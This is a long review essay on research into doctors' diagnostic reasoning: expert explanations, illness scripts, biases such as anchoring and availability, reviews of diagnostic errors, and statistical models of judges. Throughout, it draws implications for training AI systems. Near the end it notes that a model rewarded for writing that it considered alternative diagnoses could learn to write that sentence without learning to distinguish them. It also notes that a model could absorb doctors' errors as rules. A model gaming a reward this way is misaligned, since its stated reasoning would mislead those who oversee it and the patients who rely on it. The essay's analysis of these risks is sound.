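To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target in examinations, a test needs about 10 cases if the correlation between cases is 0.3, and 36 if it is 0.1. A developer choosing experts for an AI system to imitate would need to judge them on just as many cases. Someone who reasons superbly about a torn aorta may be only average on kidney disease, and watching them solve two or three cases will not reveal it.

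### Reasoning forward from the findings

Vimla Patel and Guy Groen thought they had found a procedure that distinguished experts. In *Knowledge Based Solution Strategies in Medical Reasoning* (1986), they gave seven cardiologists a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and valves, and asked them to diagnose it and explain what was happening in the body. They split each explanation into propositions, each linking two ideas, and traced how one led to the next. Cardiologists who made the right diagnosis reasoned forward, from the findings to the disease. The others mixed this with backward reasoning, starting from a suspected disease and looking for findings to fit it.

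A physician reasoning forward about the man with chest pain would start with the sudden pain that spread to his back, infer a tear in a large artery, and order a CT scan. A physician reasoning backward would first suspect a heart attack and then note that his troponin and ECG fit.

Norman, with Kevin Eva and Lee Brooks, developed a serious objection. Patel and Groen took their evidence from explanations that the cardiologists gave after reading the case. A physician who already knows the answer can present the findings as though they led straight to it, so forward explanations may be a result of diagnosing correctly rather than evidence that forward reasoning led to the diagnosis. When Norman and others tested this by telling students which way to reason about ECGs, the best results came from a combination that began with backward reasoning.

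Experts' explanations are an obvious source of worked examples for a language model, but this dispute is a reason to use them cautiously. Explanations that move neatly from findings to diagnosis may show how experts justify a diagnosis once they have it, and leave out the false starts.

### How experts compress what they know

Experienced chess players can look at a position for five seconds and recall where about 80% of the pieces stood. Researchers expected expert physicians to show a similar memory for patients, but they mostly did not. In many studies, advanced students and trainees remembered more about a case than novices or experts did, a result known as the intermediate effect.

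Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, tried to explain it. They gave 120 people a 270-word description of a case of endocarditis in a young drug user, which they divided into 71 propositions. The participants were 24 internists (hospital specialists in adult medicine), 72 medical students in their second, fourth or sixth year, and 24 first-year health sciences students who stood in for laypeople. Each person read the description for either three and a half minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds, then wrote down everything they remembered, made a diagnosis and explained the disease process.

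With the longest reading time, the medical students recalled the most and the internists recalled less than the laypeople, although the internists' diagnoses were the most accurate. With only 30 seconds, the students lost their advantage over the internists, whose recall hardly depended on reading time.

Schmidt and Boshuizen explain this as knowledge compression, which they call encapsulation. A student learns endocarditis as a chain of causes: a dirty needle carries bacteria into the blood, the bacteria settle on a heart valve, the tissue becomes inflamed, and fever, chills and a racing pulse follow. Working through the chain takes time and fixes the details in memory. After seeing several such patients, the student starts to use one word, "sepsis", for the body's dangerous reaction to an infection and much of what leads up to it. In the endocarditis case, the phrase "septic condition"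 covered 26 of the 71 propositions. The internists' recall was short because it contained about five times as many of these summaries as even the sixth-year students'.

The written explanations differed in the same way. One fourth-year student produced 42 propositions and tried to account for almost every symptom. The student traced the infection to a cat bite mentioned in the case, but the researchers gave credit for contaminated needles. An internist with 11 years' experience produced 10 propositions and did not mention bacteria. A grader marking for completeness would probably have preferred the student's explanation.

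The internist could have forgotten the biology, remembered it but stopped using it, or compressed it into clinical terms. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes an experiment that tried to distinguish compression from the other two. Twenty people with different levels of expertise thought aloud as they read 20 cards about a patient with an inflamed pancreas, and then explained the disease. Students mentioned more biology than experts while thinking aloud. But only 14.9% of the novices' material overlapped between the two accounts, compared with 56.2% of the experts'. Schmidt and Boshuizen took this to mean that experts' clinical terms stay connected to the underlying biology. Even so, the experts' overlap was only partial, so their explanations still differed considerably from what they said during the diagnosis.

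The evidence for compression is better than the evidence for the intermediate effect, the memory finding that inspired it. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) reports a repeat of most of the 1993 study, using four cases. Accuracy rose with expertise, but the intermediate effect did not appear. De Bruin, van de Wiel and colleagues did find the effect in all three of their conditions, and experts still processed cases in compressed form even under considerable pressure.

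### An illness script written out

With more patients, Schmidt and Boshuizen argue, compressed knowledge settles into illness scripts. Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows called the three parts of a script the enabling conditions, the fault and the consequences. A script for a torn aorta might look like this, with the man from the emergency department set against it:

| Part of the script | Torn aorta | The man with chest pain |
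|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | Older age, male sex, long-standing high blood pressure, a widened aorta, an inherited weakness of connective tissue | Aged 60 and male; blood pressure history and family history unknown |
| Fault | The inner layer of the aorta tears and blood forces the wall apart | Unknown without a scan |
| Consequences | Sudden severe pain, often reaching the back; sometimes a weaker pulse in one arm, or signs that the heart, brain or a limb is short of blood | Sudden pain that spread to the back; ECG changes; pulses not yet compared |

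The gaps in the last column suggest what the doctor should ask about and examine next. The ECG changes also fit a heart attack, so the doctor has to compare scripts and not just find one that matches.

Enabling conditions seem to matter most to experienced doctors. In an experiment by Hobus and colleagues that Schmidt and Boshuizen describe, family physicians saw 32 cases, each with a brief chart, a photograph of the patient and the main complaint. Experienced physicians diagnosed almost 40% correctly, and new physicians 27%. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the chart and photograph. The experienced physicians' correct diagnoses fell by about half, while the new physicians' results barely changed. Because the researchers removed both together, we can't tell how much of the loss came from each.

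Scripts also affect how experts report a case. Coughlin gave novices and experts a case with its sentences scrambled. This disrupted the novices' recall, but the experts retold the case in the usual script order. The order of an expert's account may therefore reflect how they store knowledge of the disease rather than the order in which they learned or considered the facts.

### Can people report their own reasoning?

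All of this research relies on what people say about their thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked for their reasons, they offer a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, much as an onlooker would.

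Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that whether people can report their thinking accurately depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report the thoughts currently in their attention, and saying them aloud may slow the work but does not normally change its course. But when people are asked why they did something, as the shoppers were, they must infer the cause if it never entered their attention.

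On this account, a doctor could accurately say, "I'm wondering about the aorta, so I'll ask about his back", but might be unable to say what brought the aorta to mind. That is a large omission, because the quality of their first hypotheses distinguished experts in the early recordings. McGuire doubted that ideas which "pop" into a clinician's head within moments were hypotheses, and thought they looked more like matches to a stored pattern. Gee, Anakin and colleagues (2017) interviewed 14 senior clinicians in New Zealand for *Using theory to interpret how senior clinicians define, learn, and teach clinical reasoning*. The clinicians described much of their reasoning as automatic. None could recall anyone explicitly teaching it to them, and one described learning it "by osmosis".

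Sprafka tested directly whether thinking aloud changes diagnosis. She gave 30 medical students three written cases and had some think aloud. She also told some to form hypotheses early, told others to wait, and let the rest choose. Thinking aloud made little difference overall, which supports Ericsson and Simon, but on one of the three cases the students who thought aloud produced more hypotheses. With 30 students spread over six combinations of instructions, she could easily have missed a modest effect, and she did not test experts.

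Experts may be more sensitive than others to requests for detail. Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall*, told participants to elaborate on a case as they studied it. The instruction altered only the experts' recall, and the researchers suggested that it had disrupted how experts normally process a case. They measured memory, not diagnosis, but their result fits Ericsson and Simon's warning about asking for more than a running commentary. Developers make that kind of request when they ask specialists to write out every step for an AI system, and the specialists may supply steps they would normally skip.

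Think-aloud studies are good evidence of which diagnoses a doctor considered and which questions the doctor used to test them, but weaker evidence of why a diagnosis came to mind or how much each finding influenced the decision. Researchers can check the influence of findings by comparing the ones doctors say they use with the ones that statistically predict their decisions. Similar doubts apply to the stated reasoning of language models.

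### What reaches the medical record

Developers usually have medical notes rather than recordings of doctors thinking aloud. Doctors write these notes for colleagues, billing departments and lawyers as well as for themselves. For *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians about how much of their reasoning these notes contain and interviewed four physicians at length.

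The physicians averaged 3.21 on a five-point scale for putting their reasoning into words and into the notes, and 3.54 for tacit reasoning, which combined reliance on intuition with difficulty explaining their thinking. They wrote that notes tend to record conclusions but leave out uncertainty, rejected diagnoses and how a patient has changed over time. One hospital trainee described notes as compressed products of workflow and billing. Physicians who used AI to draft notes gave the drafts 2.54 out of 5 for how well they matched their own reasoning.

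These numbers are ratings, so 3.21 out of 5 does not mean that 64% of a doctor's reasoning reaches the record. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and may not represent physicians generally. Nisbett and Wilson's objection also applies to people's estimates of how much of their thinking they cannot express. The survey is best read as physicians' testimony that notes are incomplete, but it doesn't measure how incomplete they are.

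Still, what physicians say is consistent with the experiments. An internist who writes "septic, probable endocarditis" leaves out the chain of causes, which they no longer spell out, and whatever first made them suspect the disease. A model trained to reproduce such notes would learn to write the same words, but it would not learn from the notes alone when those words are justified.

### More than one expert process

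Even a complete record would show only how one physician reasoned about one case. Elstein and Schwarz think that clinicians choose their method to suit the problem, recognising easy cases and testing hypotheses on hard ones. Whether a case is easy depends on the physician. Patel and her colleagues found that specialists explained more of the underlying biology when a case came from outside their own field, and that, within a field, those who did more research and saw fewer patients also relied on it more. Experts tend to compress their reasoning on routine cases, but Norman found that in very difficult kidney cases, expert kidney specialists used far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful.

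Two good doctors might therefore reach the same diagnosis for the man with chest pain through different steps. A system rewarded for reproducing one doctor's steps would score lower for taking the other's. Developers can avoid this by rewarding any step that experts approve of.

Teaching experiments offer some evidence on whether learners benefit from copying how experts talk and reason. Good diagnosticians tend to restate a patient's story in paired opposites, such as sudden or gradual, and one joint or many. *Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a patient who wakes with a swollen, agonising knee and has had two similar attacks in two years, which an expert might call acute, recurrent pain in a single large joint. In an experiment Norman describes, students who learned to talk this way used many more of the expert terms, but their diagnoses were about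 as accurate as those of other students. Schmidt and Mamede found that courses in general reasoning had little or no effect on diagnostic performance, while exercises that built knowledge of particular diseases looked more promising.

Spelling out steps can still help a learner, even when experts no longer use them. Nicole Woods and her colleagues taught one group of students how diseases cause their symptoms and another group how likely each symptom was. The groups did equally well at first, but a week later those who had learned the causes were about 10% ahead. This suggests that the most useful steps for teaching may differ from the steps an expert takes. It is only a hint about how to train language models, because they do not learn as students do.

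Norman thought medical schools should test students by counting correct answers on many short problems instead of scrutinising their reasoning on a few, because many routes lead to a correct diagnosis and success on one case predicts so little about the next. That is an argument for judging results, but developers working from hospital records, unlike examiners, often cannot choose cases for which they know the right answer.

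## Where experts' shortcuts work and where they fail

A physician's first ideas about a case strongly influence whether the final diagnosis is right, yet physicians often can't say where those ideas came from. Psychologists attribute many of them to heuristics, mental shortcuts that are fast and usually right but fail in predictable situations. An AI system that copied physicians could pick up these failures too. Evidence from controlled experiments conflicts with evidence from reviews of real errors on how much harm the shortcuts do and what would prevent it.

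### Fast and slow reasoning

Most researchers in this area use dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Fast reasoning, or System 1, automatically matches a situation to something in memory, with little effort. Slow reasoning, or System 2, works through the evidence deliberately, and working memory limits it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, puts that limit at about four items at once.

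A doctor who thinks "heart attack" the moment a 60-year-old man describes crushing chest pain is reasoning fast. If she then lists the other possible causes and checks which findings fit each, she is reasoning slowly. In practice, doctors tend to blend the two.

Fast recognition can work well. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with around 70% accuracy after seeing them for 200 milliseconds. If half of the images were abnormal, guessing would give 50%, so the radiologists did better than chance, but they were still wrong almost a third of the time.

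Quick diagnoses are often correct. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, gave eight written cases to 117 residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. The residents averaged 115 seconds on the cases they got right and 129 seconds on those they got wrong. Earlier studies had found that faster doctors were at least as accurate as slower ones, but the faster doctors may have been more skilled. This experiment avoided that problem by comparing each resident's correct answers with the same resident's mistakes. It doesn't show that speed improves accuracy, because easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and easier to get right, but it does suggest that speed alone is a poor sign of error.

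Residents' confidence was only a partial guide to their accuracy. They were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, but a resident's average confidence barely predicted their average accuracy.

### When a remembered case helps and when it misleads

Because fast reasoning draws on memory, researchers can test it by controlling which cases a doctor has just seen. Brooks, Norman and Allen found that doctors diagnosed a skin condition more accurately after seeing a similar case. Hatala and colleagues found that medically irrelevant similarities, such as the patient's occupation, can also influence a diagnosis. Schmidt and Mamede describe both results as evidence of the same process, in which memory supplies a match that may or may not be good.

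When a diagnosis seems more likely than it is because it comes easily to mind, psychologists call the error availability bias. Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues tested for it in Rotterdam in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), with 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents in internal medicine. The experiment had three phases:

1. The residents judged whether the diagnoses supplied with six cases were correct.
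2. They diagnosed eight new cases quickly. Four resembled cases from the first phase but had different diagnoses.
3. They diagnosed those four look-alikes again, this time by reflection, a structured reanalysis of the findings.

In the second phase, the second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the other cases. They also gave the diagnosis from the first phase twice as often when they had recently seen it. The first-year residents did better on the look-alikes, scoring 2.03 on them and 1.42 on the rest. Reflection raised the look-alike scores to 2.03 for the second-years and 2.31 for the first-years.

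Doctors may need some experience before a remembered case can mislead them. But the groups were small and only a year of training separated them, so the experiment is weak evidence for the headline of Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010). The article quotes a more useful point from an editorial by Steven Pauker and John Wong, who noted that the experiment gave doctors no way to tell when a usually helpful shortcut has started to mislead them.

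Reading about a disease can have a similar effect. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry for one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 0.70 on those resembling the other.

Staal and colleagues used Mamede's method with their 117 residents and found no significant availability bias. The bias seems to be real but to depend on which cases and doctors the researchers choose.

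Misleading details within a case can do more damage. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 58 fourth-year medical students diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case had one version without a distracting detail, one with the detail at the beginning, and one with it at the end. For example, a lawyer with cirrhosis had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, a detail that tempted students to diagnose a recurrence of the cancer.

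| Version of the case | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors that matched the distracting detail (0 to 1) | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting detail | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 seconds |
| Detail at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 seconds |
| Detail at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 seconds |

Students read significantly faster only when the detail came first. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, accepting a diagnosis early and giving little further thought to alternatives. They acknowledge that the students may instead have read on mainly to confirm their first idea. Students were also told to work quickly and told that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect. They were also far from expert, scoring 0.27 even without any distraction.

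*Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 19 residents read 12 cases, each with a diagnosis that supposedly came from a colleague. The residents were right in 57% of cases when the suggested diagnosis was correct and in 20% when it was wrong. Every case included a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

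Residents who rejected a wrong suggestion and found the right diagnosis had looked at the findings that supported that diagnosis for an average of 6.3 seconds. Those who failed to find it had looked at the same findings for 3.9 seconds, about as long as residents who had received the correct suggestion. So they had seen the evidence but may not have known what it meant.

### A rare disease and a positive test

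Some errors come from judging a diagnosis by how well the evidence seems to fit, without considering the disease's base rate, which is the proportion of people who have it before testing. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a person chosen at random tests positive, the chance that they have the disease is about 2%. Many people first think that the person probably has it, perhaps with a 95% chance.

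Among 1,000 people, the test will correctly identify the one who is ill. It will also give a positive result for about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. Only about 1 in 51 of those with a positive result has the disease:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

The answer changes if a doctor chooses whom to test. If 1 in 10 of the chosen patients has the disease, 1,000 tests will produce 100 true positives and 45 false ones, so a positive result will mean a 69% chance of disease. A doctor's quick sense that something is wrong with a patient can therefore make a positive result much more likely to be correct.

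The base rate was even lower in the Swedish emergency departments, where about 1 visit in 6,400 involved aortic dissection or a closely related condition. The same imaginary test, given at every visit, would find all 98 cases but also produce about 31,500 false alarms.

A doctor who considers a heart attack before a torn aorta is using base rates sensibly but will still be wrong about some patients. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) points out that slow, probability-based reasoning inevitably misses a few rare diseases that resemble common ones. A reviewer who sees only the missed cases could mistake sound reasoning for bias.

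### What reviews of real errors blame

Diagnostic errors are common, though estimates vary with the setting and the definition. Sánchez cites an error rate of 5.08% in US outpatient care, or about 12 million adults a year. He also cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm.

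Reviewers have tried to find the causes of diagnostic errors by working backwards from known cases. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) examined 100 errors collected from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Thirty-three of the patients had died. The reviewers read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. They found cognitive problems such as faulty thinking in 74 cases and problems with the organisation of care, such as poor communication, in 65. Many cases had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and missing knowledge was rare.

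In a more intensive review, *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (2021), the emergency physicians Pat Croskerry and Sam Campbell examined 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments and took the doctors involved through a detailed reconstruction of their thinking. They counted 168 instances of bias, or between five and six per case on average. The most frequent was anchoring, which *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* defines as fixing on striking features of a patient's first presentation and failing to adjust when later information arrives.

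Other reviewers found missing knowledge much more often. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* analysed 181 errors from closed malpractice claims. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents each reviewed one of their own cases using a reference list of biases.

| Review | Cases | Faults in thinking | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* | 100 | Cognitive factors in 74% | About 3% |
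| Croskerry and Campbell | 30 | Anchoring in 16 cases, among many other biases | 5 cases (17%) |
| *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* | 181 | Failures of judgement in 79% | 48% |
| *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* | 24 | Anchoring in 12 cases | 11 cases (46%) |

The 3% figure for Graber's review comes from *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), which uses one of the review's cases to show how much the figure depends on how errors are classified. Doctors wrongly diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a high white blood cell count. The count was stable, and the patient actually had myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disease. The reviewers blamed the doctors for giving one finding too much weight. But if the doctors did not know that the syndrome could look like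 this, the error could also be classified as a lack of knowledge.

Reviewers also know the outcome of the case. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder* (2016), Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino tested how this knowledge affects the number of biases reviewers report. They gave eight ambiguous cases to members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who presumably took more interest in diagnostic error than most physicians do. Half of the outcomes implied a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one. The reviewers reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong.

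They also disagreed about which biases were present. For individual biases, their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.044 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* likewise found that knowing the outcome affected how physicians judged cases in acute care.

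Croskerry and Campbell reply that learning from hindsight is different from hindsight bias, and that a knowledgeable, objective review can keep the distortion small. They also note that psychologists have defined the individual biases precisely. Neither point explains why Zwaan's reviewers, who were knowledgeable, could not apply the definitions consistently. Croskerry and Campbell themselves call every bias they identified "probable", because nobody can observe a bias directly.

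Another weakness is that many reviews include only errors. If doctors settled on a diagnosis early in 60% of all cases, right or wrong, reviewers would find early commitment in about 60% of the errors even if it caused none of them. To learn whether it does harm, they would have to look for it in correct diagnoses too. Zwaan and colleagues included correct diagnoses when they reviewed the records of patients with breathlessness at five Dutch hospitals. Doctors often gathered too little information, especially in cases with errors and harm, but inadequate knowledge also contributed to their mistakes.

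### Bias or missing knowledge

Croskerry has long argued that biases cause many diagnostic errors and that doctors can learn to counteract them. Croskerry and Campbell conclude from their 30 cases that doctors fail to apply medical knowledge far more often than they lack it. *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning*, a 2010 review by Norman and Eva, describes a similar view as the consensus but argues that heuristics usually serve doctors well and that specific gaps in knowledge explain the failures. The subtitle of *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, also gives knowledge "the central role" in diagnostic expertise.

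The dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge. Suppose a doctor could list the signs of a torn aorta in an examination but didn't think of one when a patient described sudden pain spreading to his back. Croskerry and Campbell would say the doctor had the knowledge and failed to use it. Mamede and her colleagues would ask how strongly the doctor's memory linked sudden back pain with the aorta, and they would count a weak link as a defect in knowledge, even though the doctor could pass the examination.

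The two views still lead to different predictions. If bias is the main cause of errors, doctors should make fewer of them when they slow down or learn to recognise biases, whatever the disease. If lack of knowledge is the main cause, such general advice should do little, and doctors should be protected from error only with diseases they know well.

Mamede and colleagues tested the second prediction with 62 residents in Rotterdam. After the usual attempt to induce availability bias, the residents took a rapid knowledge test. A disease appeared on the screen, followed by 24 findings one at a time, and the residents had up to two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to that disease. The researchers were interested in distinguishing features, the findings that separate a disease from others that resemble it.

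Residents in the better-informed half gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in the four look-alike cases, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. The groups had similar experience and spent almost exactly the same time on these cases, so extra deliberation does not explain the difference. The researchers measured the residents' existing knowledge rather than varying it, so the better-informed residents may have differed in some other way. Across all 62 residents, the attempt to induce bias had no significant effect.

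Croskerry and Campbell raise a serious objection to experiments of this kind. Written cases leave out the noise, interruptions and fatigue of an emergency department, and they cite a review in which 77% of 213 studies of medical biases and heuristics used hypothetical cases. Fatigue contributed to 7 of the 30 real errors they examined. The experiments can establish that a particular influence changes a diagnosis, but not how often it does so during a night shift. Reviews of real errors cover the right setting but have trouble establishing causes. Sánchez judges that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to errors to a comparable degree, which seems reasonable given such mixed evidence.

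### Teaching a procedure or teaching the differences

Trials of training are a more practical test, because each side recommends a different remedy. The simplest remedy is to slow down, but Hartigan and colleagues describe several studies in which this had no effect on accuracy. In one, by Norman, residents spent longer on the cases and did no better.

Training about bias has a slightly better but still mixed record. Doctors can learn to name and define biases, and afterwards they often say they feel better at spotting them. In one trial that Hartigan and colleagues describe, a workshop did not improve family medicine residents' ability to recognise their own risk of bias with real patients. In another, medical students who learned strategies for overriding their first impressions made as many errors as before.

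There are exceptions. Jenkins trained mental health professionals to avoid cognitive errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, and they became more accurate on written cases. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites an experiment by Chew and colleagues in which students who had learned about biases outperformed a comparison group, although the researchers did not randomly assign students to the groups. In both studies, the test cases contained the kinds of trap described in the training. Students who expect a trap may find it more easily than a doctor would on an ordinary day, when most first impressions are right.

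One experiment tested two kinds of checklist for doctors. A checklist that prompted them to look for flaws in their own thinking brought no significant benefit, but a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved their accuracy.

Reflection falls somewhere between the two remedies. It is a procedure, but each step requires medical knowledge, because the doctor has to list the findings that support or contradict each possible diagnosis. In another experiment by Mamede, conscious analysis improved residents' accuracy on complex cases, while medical students did worse. A student who doesn't know which findings suggest a torn aorta gains little from analyzing the case carefully.

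The best evidence for teaching knowledge comes from a randomised trial with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian hospitals. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, gave each resident a single two-hour training session. The cases were split evenly between diseases that cause jaundice and diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea, and each resident worked on only one set.

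For every case, the residents made a diagnosis and then filled in a table of alternatives. They listed the findings for and against each one, and any they expected but did not see. They rated how likely each diagnosis was and identified the distinguishing features. They then compared their tables with four experts' tables and marked the features they had missed.

A week later, the researchers tried to induce availability bias. The residents judged several diagnoses, including either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled bowel disease, but all six had other diagnoses.

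On the cases that resembled the disease they had just seen, residents who had trained on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1. Those who had trained on the other group scored 0.24 and gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often.

All the residents had practised the same procedure, listing evidence for and against each alternative diagnosis. If this had given them a general defence against bias, it should have worked whichever diseases they had practised on, but it protected them only on the diseases they had studied. This fits the older finding of content specificity, that success on one case poorly predicts success on another.

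The benefit was modest in absolute terms, since residents with a score of 0.40 still got most of these deliberately difficult cases wrong. Nobody has shown that it lasts beyond a week or reduces errors with real patients. In one of the related exercises that Schmidt and Mamede describe, students who practised reading ECGs of several conditions mixed together later outperformed students who had practised one condition at a time, presumably because they had to notice the differences between them.

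### What an AI system would inherit

An AI system trained on doctors' verdicts would learn some of their biases more readily than others, depending largely on whether the cause of the mistake appears in the data. Suppose a doctor misses a torn aorta because she treated two heart attacks that morning. The patient's record does not mention the other two patients, so her mistake looks random in the data. Across thousands of doctors with different recent patients, such errors would partly cancel out.

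Doctors' errors would not cancel out if the cause were in the record. A triage note might mention an old heart attack, or a colleague might have typed in a provisional diagnosis. If many doctors respond to the same words with the same mistake, the model can learn the mistake as a rule. The students in the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues are a rough example. When the distracting detail came first, errors that matched it were about three times as common as correct diagnoses. A model rewarded for agreeing with those answers would learn to make the same errors.

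Sánchez lists anchoring, availability and premature closure as typical human errors, and shortcut learning and badly chosen labels as typical machine errors. These categories overlap when a machine is trained on experts' verdicts, because a diagnosis that a doctor got wrong through premature closure or tiredness becomes a bad label.

A system could also copy an expert's assumptions about a disease's base rate. A specialist who sees only referred patients may rightly treat a positive test as strong evidence. A model that read the test the same way when screening the general public, where the disease is much rarer, would raise many false alarms.

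Supervising the steps would let experts correct some of these faults, provided they could identify them reliably. The experiment by Zwaan and colleagues suggests they might not. If developers asked physicians to penalize any step that showed anchoring or premature closure, the physicians would disagree about which steps to penalize, and they would find about twice as many faults if they knew the diagnosis was wrong.

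Markers might agree more often on narrower questions about medicine. For the man with chest pain, they could ask whether the system compared the pulses in his arms, and whether it knew that a weaker pulse on one side points towards a torn aorta. The Brazilian trial suggests that this kind of knowledge protected doctors but a general procedure did not. A model rewarded only for writing that it had considered other diagnoses could learn to write that sentence without learning how to tell the diagnoses apart.

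## Formulas that predict experts and outperform them

Psychologists have also studied expert judgment without asking experts how they think. They record the information an expert received and the decision the expert made, then fit a formula that predicts the decision from the information. They call this formula a model of the judge. They built the first of these models to describe clinicians, but many were slightly more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

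### Clinicians against formulas

This work grew out of older comparisons between clinicians and formulas. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 studies that compared clinicians, who weighed the facts about a person in their heads, with formulas that added up the facts based on the outcomes of past cases. Dawes (1972) reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that the formula won or tied in every study. Meehl originally counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but Grove and Meehl (1996) explain in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that he had scored it wrongly.

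*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest comparison, covering 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in many studies. Grove and Meehl counted only eight studies that favoured the clinicians. They suspected that chance explained some of these results and that in other cases the clinicians had more information than the formula.

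Such formulas need a record of what happened to past patients, so they are an early form of outcome-based training. Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist in Oregon, wanted to know whether anything could improve a clinician's predictions when no such record exists. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller.

### The lens model

Goldberg used a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In Brunswik's lens model, a judge cannot observe the truth directly and has to infer it from cues, as if looking through a lens. For the man with chest pain, the truth is the state of his aorta, and the cues include the sudden onset, the pain in his back and his ECG. Researchers fit one formula that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judge's opinion from the same cues. The lens model equation then breaks the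 judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All five quantities are correlations:

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between their judgments and the truth.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as they deserve.
- $R_e$ is environmental predictability, or how well the best formula of this kind predicts the truth from the cues.
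- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency, or how well a formula predicts their judgments from the cues.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something valid that simple addition misses, such as that back pain matters more when the pain began suddenly.

Suppose $G$ is 0.9, $R_e$ is 0.8 and $R_s$ is 0.7, and ignore the term containing $C$. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A model of the judge applies the same weights to every patient, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Building the model adds no information about any patient's true condition. Its accuracy is higher because it always gives the same answer to the same facts, which a doctor might not do at the end of a night shift.

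Consistency can't make up for bad weights, though. If $G$ were 0.5, the model would reach only 0.40 and do worse than the inconsistent judge in the first example. A model also may not beat the judge it is based on, because a formula that only adds up cues loses whatever the judge gained through $C$.

### Psychologists against models of themselves

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Staff at seven hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from each patient's 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then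 compared both the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

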